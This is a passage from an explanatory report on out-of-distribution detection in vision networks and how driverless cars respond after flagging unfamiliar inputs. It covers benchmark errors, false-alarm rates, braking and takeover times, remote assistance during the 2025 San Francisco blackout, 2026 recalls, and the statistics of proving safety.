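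Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues let the Mahalanobis detector use only the directions that best separated a particular collection, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those directions made detection worse on other collections. A feature that responds to quilted fabric helps detect a mattress but not a fallen ladder, and the developer can't know which will appear.

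They also tested the usual remedies:

- **Combining features with logits** did not consistently beat using either alone. CORE, which does this in a different way, was not among the methods they tested.
- **Outlier exposure** improved detection in most tests with novel classes, but not for handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%, so a car might become better at rejecting mattresses and worse at reading stop signs in fog.
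- **An extra "none" class** worked only for objects similar to the outliers used in training. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its outliers, rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- **Measuring model uncertainty**, as ensembles do, can become less useful with more training data. As the data settle what the network's weights should be, there is less uncertainty left to measure, even for objects the network has never seen. In a three-class test, detection got worse as the training set grew.
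- **Larger models and training sets** helped slowly. With DINOv2, a very large transformer trained on images from the internet, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on a hard test, and the best real detector did considerably worse than the oracle.

This is a strong case against assuming that a detector will work on every unfamiliar input. It is a weaker case against using detectors at all, because a detector that measures the wrong thing often still gives the right result. Most plants don't look like any of the ImageNet classes, so a detector of unusual features finds them easily. Li and colleagues also say that extensive training on many classes generally improves detection. Their argument mainly explains why a developer can't infer much about how a detector will perform on dogs from its success with plants.

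### Noticing what is missing

Dietterich and a co-author hypothesize that networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. This familiarity hypothesis would explain more specifically when the maximum logit succeeds and fails. In one network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for an image of a novel class.

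If this is right, hiding part of a familiar object should cause a false alarm. A branch across a stop sign covers some of the features that raise the "stop" logit, so the detector would treat the sign as unfamiliar. Dietterich and his co-author simulated such obstructions by blurring the main object in familiar photographs. The AUROC for telling these photographs from images of novel classes fell from 0.671 to 0.540.

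The hypothesis also predicts the opposite error when a known and a novel object appear together. If a mattress is leaning against a stop sign, the sign's familiar features keep the logit high, so the detector misses the mattress. Scoring each object separately would help, but the system must first draw a box around the mattress, and object detectors often treat unknown objects as background.

The network will also accept a novel object as known if it has the familiar features. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confidently mistake novel classes for very similar known ones. The network in Li and colleagues' experiment made this mistake with dogs because they had most of the features it used to identify cats.

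One way to improve detection is to have the network learn more features. Dietterich and his co-author trained a network on ten known classes plus 80 others, then detected unfamiliar inputs using only the logits of the ten known classes. Its AUROC on ten further classes was 0.886, compared with 0.757 for a network trained on the ten known classes alone. A sign classifier might be better at flagging a mattress as unfamiliar after learning to recognise furniture, vehicles and animals, even if none of its training pictures showed a mattress.

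### Mistakes in the tests

Some detectors are more accurate than their test scores indicate. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large set of industrial images for testing, describes two kinds of contamination in older ImageNet tests. A test may treat "hayfield" as unfamiliar although "hay" is an ImageNet class, or include photographs of the sky that happen to contain aeroplanes. The test then counts an error when a detector correctly accepts these images as familiar.

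Test images wrongly labeled as unfamiliar can greatly inflate a detector's measured error rate. Suppose that 20 of 100 images labeled unfamiliar show known objects. If a detector correctly accepts those 20 and wrongly accepts 8 of the other 80, its true FPR@95 is 10%, but the measured rate is 28%.

*In or Out?* (2023) introduced a cleaner test set called NINCO and found that many detectors work better than researchers had thought. It also found that most are not reliable with every classifier, since many combinations of detector and classifier failed even very simple tests. But tests can also overstate how well detectors work. As *ICONIC-444* points out, a network trained on pictures from the internet may already have seen objects like the supposedly unfamiliar ones in the test.

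Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a bigger mistake in a test with scanned documents. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The detector was therefore right to rate them as familiar, yet its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

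Balachandran then developed a check for this leak and applied it to 24 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets in common use. The check flagged only one pair, a false alarm caused by very similar classes. This kind of leak therefore doesn't explain poor results on the standard image tests.

The corrected experiments also give some support to Li and colleagues. In 19 settings covering photographs, text and documents, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors without those labels usually did worse, but often only slightly. The gap was 0.001 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, between 0.02 and 0.10 in most tests with near OOD inputs, and 0.29 in the hardest of those tests.

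### Current scores

Better tests have not made the problem go away. These are some of the results that Rozumnyi and colleagues report for EVA02-L:

| Unfamiliar images | FPR@95 | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | ViM |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| SSB hard, with classes similar to the known ones | 33.1% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

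The new test, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of mislabelled images from ImageNet itself. Another group had re-examined the 50,000 validation images and set aside 2,597 that they could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators kept 655 of these, in which they could identify an object outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

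These images are unusually hard because people had checked each one and accepted it as a member of a known class. The training images were collected the same way, so some networks may have learned similar labelling mistakes. A mattress on a road should usually be easier to detect as unfamiliar than a misidentified fish.

In one way, though, the table makes the detectors look better than they would in use. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of 21 detectors for each test after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose one before knowing what the car will encounter. Seven different detectors came first across the 15 tests, three of them in the rows above.

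Another approach uses vision-language models, which let a developer name things outside the known classes. Let K be an image's total similarity to the known labels and N its total similarity to the extra ones. The detector rejects the image if K/(K + N) is too low. Suppose the known labels are road signs and an image of a mattress has K = 3. N might be 97 if the extra labels include "mattress", giving a share of 3%, but only 1 if the closest extra label is "billboard", giving a share of 75%.

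Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of these models on Fi-ImageNet-1k. With only the known labels, the best model had an FPR@95 of 71.8%. They then used a language model to generate 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. Adding these roughly 19,600 labels lowered the rate for one model, SigLIP2-g, to 51.3%. Adding thousands of dictionary words barely changed the rate. When they instead supplied the true names of the 522 classes in the test, it fell to 6.0%.

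SigLIP2-g can therefore tell a Denison barb from an electric ray once it has the right name to compare. Its features contain most of the necessary information, which puts it in a better position than the network that could not tell dogs from cats. The difficulty is that a developer still has to anticipate which names to include, such as "mattress".

### Training, architecture and scale

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were usually better at detecting novel classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* with 56 versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They ran 21 detectors on each version, using eight sets of unfamiliar images.

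Detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version. Among more accurate versions, the correlation was −0.08, a decline so slight that it may be safer to say the benefit stops. Earlier studies often compared networks of different designs and sizes, so some of the benefit they attributed to accuracy may have come from those differences.

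Detectors varied widely around the averages, with some losing much of their performance under modern training methods and others barely changing. Krumpl and colleagues found that methods such as Mixup narrow the range of the top logits, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation of why Mixup hurts detection.

Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer makes little difference by itself. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B had an FPR@95 of 69.2%, compared with 69.0% for ViT-B/16, a transformer of similar size. Both had trained on the same larger image collection before learning the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, which had not trained on that collection, had an FPR@95 of 80.2%. The lowest rate for a conventional classifier was 64.4%, from a transformer with about 260 times as many weights as ResNet-50.

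### Many images, or many pixels

Some changes are much easier to detect in a batch of images than in a single one. Suppose a new hospital scanner raises the average OOD score by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC for distinguishing single scans by the new and old scanners is only about 0.64. The average score of 100 independent scans has a tenth of the standard deviation, so the AUROC for distinguishing batches of that size is above 0.999.

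A hospital can therefore discover that its scanner has changed even if its detector performs poorly on individual patients. This doesn't help with a single unusual tumour, which would go unnoticed among the other 99 scans. A car also can't treat 100 video frames of the same mattress as independent evidence, because a network that mistakes the mattress for a sign in one frame will probably do so in the next.

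Benchmarks such as SegmentMeIfYouCan test how well a network marks the pixels that belong to unexpected objects in a street scene. When an object covers only a small part of the image, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong pixels than correct ones. Suppose a distant mattress covers 2,000 of an image's 2 million pixels. A detector that catches 95% of the mattress's pixels and raises false alarms on 5% of the others will mark 1,900 pixels correctly and 99,900 wrongly. Software can discard scattered pixels and keep only compact groups, but a shadow or a manhole cover can also form a compact group. For a car, the useful measures are how many whole objects the detector finds, at what distance, and how many false objects it reports per hour.

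### What would settle the question

In a convincing test, the developers would fix the network, detector and threshold before seeing the unfamiliar images. A separate team would collect those images where the system is meant to work and check by hand that none contained a known object by mistake. The unfamiliar images would include close relatives of the known classes, and novel objects beside familiar ones. The familiar images would include partly hidden objects, which are likely to cause false alarms.

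The team could then train an oracle on some of the same images. If the oracle separated the remaining images well and the detector did not, the network's features would contain the information needed to separate them, and a better detector could in principle use it. If the oracle also failed, the team would need different features, perhaps from training on more classes or from another sensor.

Repeating the test with new kinds of objects would show which side is right about progress. Li and colleagues' argument implies that a large gap between detector and oracle will remain each time, even if scores on published benchmarks keep improving. If detectors are learning something general, the gap should shrink on objects that nobody used to develop them. A good result would still apply only to the roads or patients the images came from, because Fang and colleagues' theorems rule out a detector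 that works everywhere.

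## What happens after a moving vehicle's network refuses?

A hospital can hold a difficult scan until a radiologist is free, but a car on a freeway at 108 km/h travels 30 metres every second it lacks a usable label. It has to do something in that time, and every option carries some risk. Refusing makes people safer only if the car's next action is less dangerous than acting on the network's best guess.

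The choice of action also depends on how often the detector will trigger it. A car can slow down slightly for false alarms several times an hour, but making emergency stops that often would be unacceptable.

### How often the alarm would sound

Suppose a camera network processes 10 frames a second, and one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar frames, and its FPR@95 is 60%, about the same as CORE's average. In an hour, the network processes 36,000 frames:

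- About 3.6 frames are unfamiliar. The detector flags 40% of them, which gives 1.4 true alarms.
- The other 35,996 are familiar. The detector flags 5% of them, which gives about 1,800 false alarms.

There are about 1,250 false alarms for each true one. A car can't brake at every alarm, and a driver who heard warnings this often would have good reason to ignore them.

These figures are only illustrative, because they treat each frame as a separate event. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so mistakes and unfamiliar frames both come in runs. If each odd shadow triggers 20 false alarms in a row, 90 shadows produce 1,800 false alarms. A mattress that stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames, so 3.6 unfamiliar frames an hour would mean one such object about every eight hours.

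Designers can reduce false alarms by pooling frames. Suppose the system responds only if the detector flags at least 4 of the 10 frames in a second. If errors in different frames were independent, this rule would cut false alarms to about 4 an hour and catch an unfamiliar object in 62% of the seconds when one was in view. If all ten frames in a second always agreed, the system would raise a false alarm in 5% of seconds, or 180 an hour, and catch the object in only 40% of the seconds when it was in view. Real video falls between these two cases, but a mattress that looks much the same in every frame is close to the second.

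A threshold that accepts 99.9% of familiar frames would also cut the 1,800 false alarms to 36, but it would let more unfamiliar frames through. The system can ignore strange objects that are far from the car's path. It can also match its response to the evidence, easing off the accelerator after one flagged frame but braking hard only after several flagged frames and a lidar echo from the same place.

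### Slowing down and braking

Easing off early is worth more than it may seem. The table shows what happens if a car starts to react to a solid object 40 metres ahead, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s²:

| Initial speed | Speed on reaching the object |
|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 24.5 m/s (88 km/h) |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 17.2 m/s (62 km/h) |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
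| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Stops 14 metres short |

A car that slows from 30 to 20 m/s before hitting an object does so with about 56% less energy. If the alarm is false, the passengers lose only a few seconds. Slowing down is therefore a reasonable response to weak evidence of an obstacle, although the car must still decide whether to stop.

Hard braking is riskier because of the traffic behind. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s brakes at 6 m/s², and a motorcyclist 25 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s². The motorcyclist needs a gap of 37.5 metres to avoid a crash, and so hits the car at a relative speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the car had braked at only 2 m/s² and the motorcyclist had responded the same way, the gap would have shrunk by less than 4 metres.

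Two real collisions followed this pattern. NHTSA opened investigation PE24015 in May 2024 after motorcyclists rode into the back of two Toyota Highlanders that had braked suddenly while running Zoox's software. Both riders had minor injuries. Both crashes happened in daylight and within the system's operational design domain (ODD).

Zoox later recalled 258 systems. According to NHTSA, they might brake hard unexpectedly when a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approaches rapidly from behind. In the second situation, braking endangers the motorcyclist the software is reacting to. Zoox told the regulator that its software might have reacted overcautiously to cyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025). The software was reacting to familiar road users rather than refusing unfamiliar inputs, but a car that brakes hard for a strange shadow puts the people behind it in the same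 danger.

### Stopping, and staying stopped

If a vehicle can't continue, engineers want it to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can get to by itself. On a city street this usually means parking at the kerb. To get there, the car may have to cross a lane of traffic and find a space, using the same perception software that has just refused an input. If smoke has made the camera images unusable, the car needs another way to find the kerb, such as radar and a stored map.

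Even the safest available place to stop may be a bad one. On a freeway without a shoulder, a stationary car is an obstacle to everyone behind it. Stopping on a railway crossing is more dangerous than driving on, and stopping outside a fire station may delay help for others. Cutting the power when the network refuses is therefore not a safe default for a car, although it often is for a factory robot.

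Restarting brings another risk. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox vehicle that had stopped, or was moving at less than 0.5 m/s, could in rare cases lose track of a person right beside it and drive off. Zoox considered this highly unlikely at higher speeds because the software rarely lost track of people while the vehicle was in motion. A stopped car therefore needs to check the space around it again before moving, including the areas its sensors cover least well.

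### Handing control to the driver

If the car has a driver, it can hand over control. In partially automated cars (level 2 on the industry's scale), the driver has to watch the road at all times and step in without being asked. In conditionally automated cars (level 3), the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first action, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. Mean takeover times for 520 sets of conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

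The table shows some of the average differences they found between pairs of conditions in the same study. The last two rows are each based on five or fewer studies.

| What lengthens the takeover | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Having a longer time before the deadline | 1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s |
| Taking over for the first time instead of the second | 1.00 s |
| Getting no takeover request | 0.58 s |
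| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s |
| Getting only a visual request instead of a sound | 1.41 s |
| Having had the eyes closed | 1.19 s |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have acted faster. The mean of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, while drivers in urgent situations took 2.25 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time.

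At 30 m/s, a car travels 82 metres in the 2.72 seconds an average driver needs to take over. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres, 157 in total. Automatic braking with a half-second delay needs 90 metres. If the car detects a mattress 100 metres ahead, it should brake by itself, because a driver would take over too late to stop. A handover makes more sense for something the car can anticipate by a minute or more, such as the end of its approved route.

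Average takeover times also understate the problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the mean. Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Some of the reviewed studies found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them after seven seconds, and that this may be too little time for most drivers in real conditions.

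The studies in the review recommend giving the driver anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds. From these recommendations, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, plus a 6-second buffer for the driver to complete the manoeuvre. At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels about 260 metres in those 8.65 seconds, and a mattress that far away covers very few pixels.

Drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, so asking earlier isn't a complete solution. Even with the 4-in-10 rule and independent errors, the car in the earlier example would also make about 30 false requests for every unfamiliar object it met. Liang and colleagues recommend adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation, but the car would then have to predict how quickly its driver will respond.

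Danger can also keep growing after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied recordings of partially automated cars on real roads and measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

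In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, the average margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

The recordings can't show whether the automation would have done better, since many of these situations were already getting worse. But the drivers generally decided for themselves when to intervene, and in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began to act before the automation switched off. Someone who looks up from a film at the sound of an alarm lacks that advantage, because they first have to work out what is wrong.

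### Watching without driving

The car can't issue a takeover request for an object that its detector misses, so the driver has to spot those hazards unprompted. Uber relied on its operator to do this in Tempe. People are poor at spotting hazards unprompted, and they get worse the longer they do it.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports an experiment in which 22 young adults monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They had to look at vehicles stopped at junctions and press a button if one was dangerously placed, a hazard that the car's automation could not detect (*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018). By the end of the drive, their detection rate had fallen by 30% and their reactions had slowed. They also found the task difficult and stressful, so relaxation alone doesn't explain the decline.

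In a similar experiment (Rice University, 2019), drivers' accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. They caught at most about 88% of the hazards in the first 10 minutes, so even a fresh, willing observer who expects hazards will miss some.

According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline in such tasks comes in the first 15 minutes, and it is more likely when the task is undemanding and the thing to watch for is rare. As automation improves, hazards that need the driver become rarer, so the driver becomes less likely to notice the next one. An improved system can still be safer overall, but its designers can't assume that the driver will catch the same share of its errors as before.

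Drivers may not realise that their attention has slipped. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* reports an experiment in which people using automation rated their situational awareness higher than manual drivers did. Yet they travelled further before reacting to both predictable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and unexpected ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Asking drivers whether they feel ready to take over is therefore a weak safeguard.

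### Asking someone far away

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so it sends a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how this works in the largest American fleet. The assistants answer specific requests from a car's software, which can use or reject their advice, but they don't watch any car continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

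Waymo reports a median connection delay of 150 milliseconds each way for remote assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Sending a question to an assistant abroad and receiving the reply therefore takes about half a second, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene and answer. A remote assistant can tell a waiting car whether to pass a broken traffic light, but can't respond fast enough to keep a moving car from hitting a mattress. The car has to reach a safe speed or a safe place on its own before the assistant can help.

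Practices differ between companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven developers, found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Average delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one company gave a worst case of 500. Several companies said their cars often pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without help.

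All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car. A remote assistant gave the car incorrect information, and it then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. In the terms used for clinical deferral, the car deferred to a person who was wrong in that case.

Markey is a critic of the industry, but much of the evidence comes from the companies' own replies. None of them would disclose how often its cars need help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity the assistants have, which matters most when many cars need help at once.

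Suppose 1,000 cars share 25 assistants, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 50 requests a minute. If each car asks about once an hour, roughly 17 requests arrive every minute, and the assistants are idle two-thirds of the time. If a blackout then makes 300 of the cars ask again five minutes after each answer, requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them, even though they are as quick and accurate as before. The queue grows until about 135 cars are standing still at any moment, each for about 2.7 minutes.

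### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes asked an assistant to confirm it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

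Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars met dark traffic signals from about noon without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number, and answers took longer than normal. Some cars waited at junctions until they got an answer. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its taxi service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots.

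Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo warned that the total also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an assistant.

Waymo at first declined to give the commission these numbers, with its representative citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later city hearing, gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's 829 cars, and the authority may have counted stops as vehicles. Its figure of at least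 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the blackout. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

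Waymo's account suggests that the main failure was in the response. The cars recognised most of the dark signals, and asking for confirmation was a cautious way to handle doubt. But a car that asked stayed where it was until someone replied, and the blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at once. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people to answer them when an event affects a whole district.

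Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about broken signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In effect, Waymo has chosen to have its cars refuse less often in a situation it now understands. Whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants would have told a car to wait. Cummings instead argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

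### Floods, smoke and closed freeways

Three recalls in 2026 help show where such systems fail. A car may fail to recognise a hazard, register something odd without treating its own reading as unreliable (a failure to refuse), or detect the problem and respond wrongly. The field for the cause of the defect is blank on all three recall forms, so readers have to work from the descriptions of what happened.

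Waymo's flood recall is the clearest case of a vehicle detecting a hazard but not responding safely. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. It should have stopped. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have changed the outcome, because the car had already detected the water. As an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood.

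The Zoox smoke recall is harder to classify. On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle met heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, where nobody had yet put out traffic cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote employee. Barmann (2026) notes in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* that Zoox distinguishes such guidance from remote control. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events.

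Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which covers both recognition and response. The vehicle braked and swerved, so it must have detected something, possibly the smoke itself, an object inside it or a sudden loss of visibility. The fault lay in refusing or responding if the software had registered the smoke from a distance and carried on, but in recognition if it registered nothing until the vehicle was inside. Zoox's remedy was an update to improve both detection and response, so it doesn't show which failed.

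In July 2026, NHTSA called on developers to deal with a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", as quoted in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. If he is right, developers should be able to collect enough examples to train and test on, and they can't blame every such failure on unfamiliar inputs.

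Waymo's freeway recall, covering 3,871 vehicles, involved at least two sets of events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past" signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This looks like a recognition failure, although the report doesn't specify whether the camera network missed the signs or another part of the software misinterpreted them.

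On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active construction. Waymo attributes this to its software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". That explanation leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the zone, in which case a detector that flagged the scene as strange might have helped, or recognised it and wrongly gave priority to avoiding something else. NHTSA's summary of the recall describes only the result, a car that enters a closed zone and keeps driving.

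Seven cars made the same mistake in one day because they ran the same software. Seven human drivers would not share every blind spot, though they might also follow one another through a gap in the cones. A fleet can repeat an error many times before its engineers understand the first case, so the company also needs a way to restrict the whole fleet quickly. Waymo limited freeway driving after both sets of events.

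Waymo's updated software is meant to address both possible causes by recognising construction zones better and giving them higher priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, so it no longer needs a definite detection. Waymo added more remote assistance for cars that still enter a zone, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

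## What evidence would justify trust?

Waymo changed its software after each of these incidents, but a fix for one construction zone doesn't show how the cars will handle other unfamiliar situations. People who disagree about whether to trust such systems often also disagree about what evidence would justify trust. Researchers report accuracy on a set of images, aviation engineers want a failure rate per hour, and robotaxi companies publish crashes per mile. A system can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

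### Errors per image and failures per hour

George Pappas contrasted 95% or 97% accuracy with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers want, but he didn't give the National Academies a unit for that rate. Aircraft certification uses the same number per flight hour for catastrophic failures, and the choice of unit makes an enormous difference.

A network that processes 10 camera images a second with 97% accuracy makes 1,080 errors an hour. At one error per billion images, it would still make an error about every 28,000 hours, which is 36,000 times as often as once in a billion hours.

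Most of those 1,080 errors are harmless, however. A wrong label hurts someone only if it lasts long enough to affect the car's path and the rest of the system fails to compensate. Suppose a car meets 10 objects an hour for which a wrong label would be dangerous. The network gets 1 in 100 of them wrong for long enough to matter, the other safeguards miss 1 in 10,000 of those, and half of the remaining cases injure someone. The injury rate is then

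10 × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.000005 per hour

or one injury every 200,000 hours. Accuracy per image doesn't appear in this calculation. One network with 97% accuracy might scatter its errors over single frames, which a tracker can smooth out. Another might make all its errors on the same few objects and mislabel each of them for as long as it is in view. Dietterich told the National Academies that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a person could be hit.

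How low the rate must be depends on what society will accept. In their full report, the National Academies call a system safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, is below the "tolerable risk" for its setting. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between military and commercial use. Engineers then divide the permitted risk among the parts of the system. Functional safety standards grade those parts from safety integrity level 1, which might suit traffic lights, to level 4, for systems such as an airliner's electronic flight controls.

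The National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jet flights in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Human driving is far more dangerous than aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure of a given type per billion hours. NHTSA (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads in 2025, or about 330 deaths per billion hours of driving at an average of 30 mph. The comparison is loose because the aviation target applies to each type of failure separately, but it shows that a driverless car could be many times safer than a human driver and still fall far short of an aircraft standard.

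### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run n trials without a failure, and each trial has the same small probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

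p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the zero-error case of Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound with δ = 0.05. To show that the failure rate is below a given limit, a failure-free record must therefore be long enough that a system failing at that limit would have failed about three times.

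To demonstrate a rate below one failure per billion hours, a system would need to run for three billion hours without a failure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts Waymo's entire fleet at 4,488 vehicles. If they all drove day and night, they would take about 76 years to reach three billion hours.

Deaths per mile are easier to test, but the test still takes hundreds of millions of miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculates that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The rate for 2025 gives almost the same distance, about 273 million miles. But NHTSA's *Traffic Safety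 Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate lasted all year, the distance would rise to about 303 million miles, because safer human driving sets a harder standard.

These distances are minimums, since they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to answer harder questions, all with 95% confidence:

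| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What its rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The middle row requires so many miles because random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count. Knowing a rate to within 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. By the formula behind the last row, roughly 1.1 billion miles would be enough to show that a fleet with half the death rate was safer.

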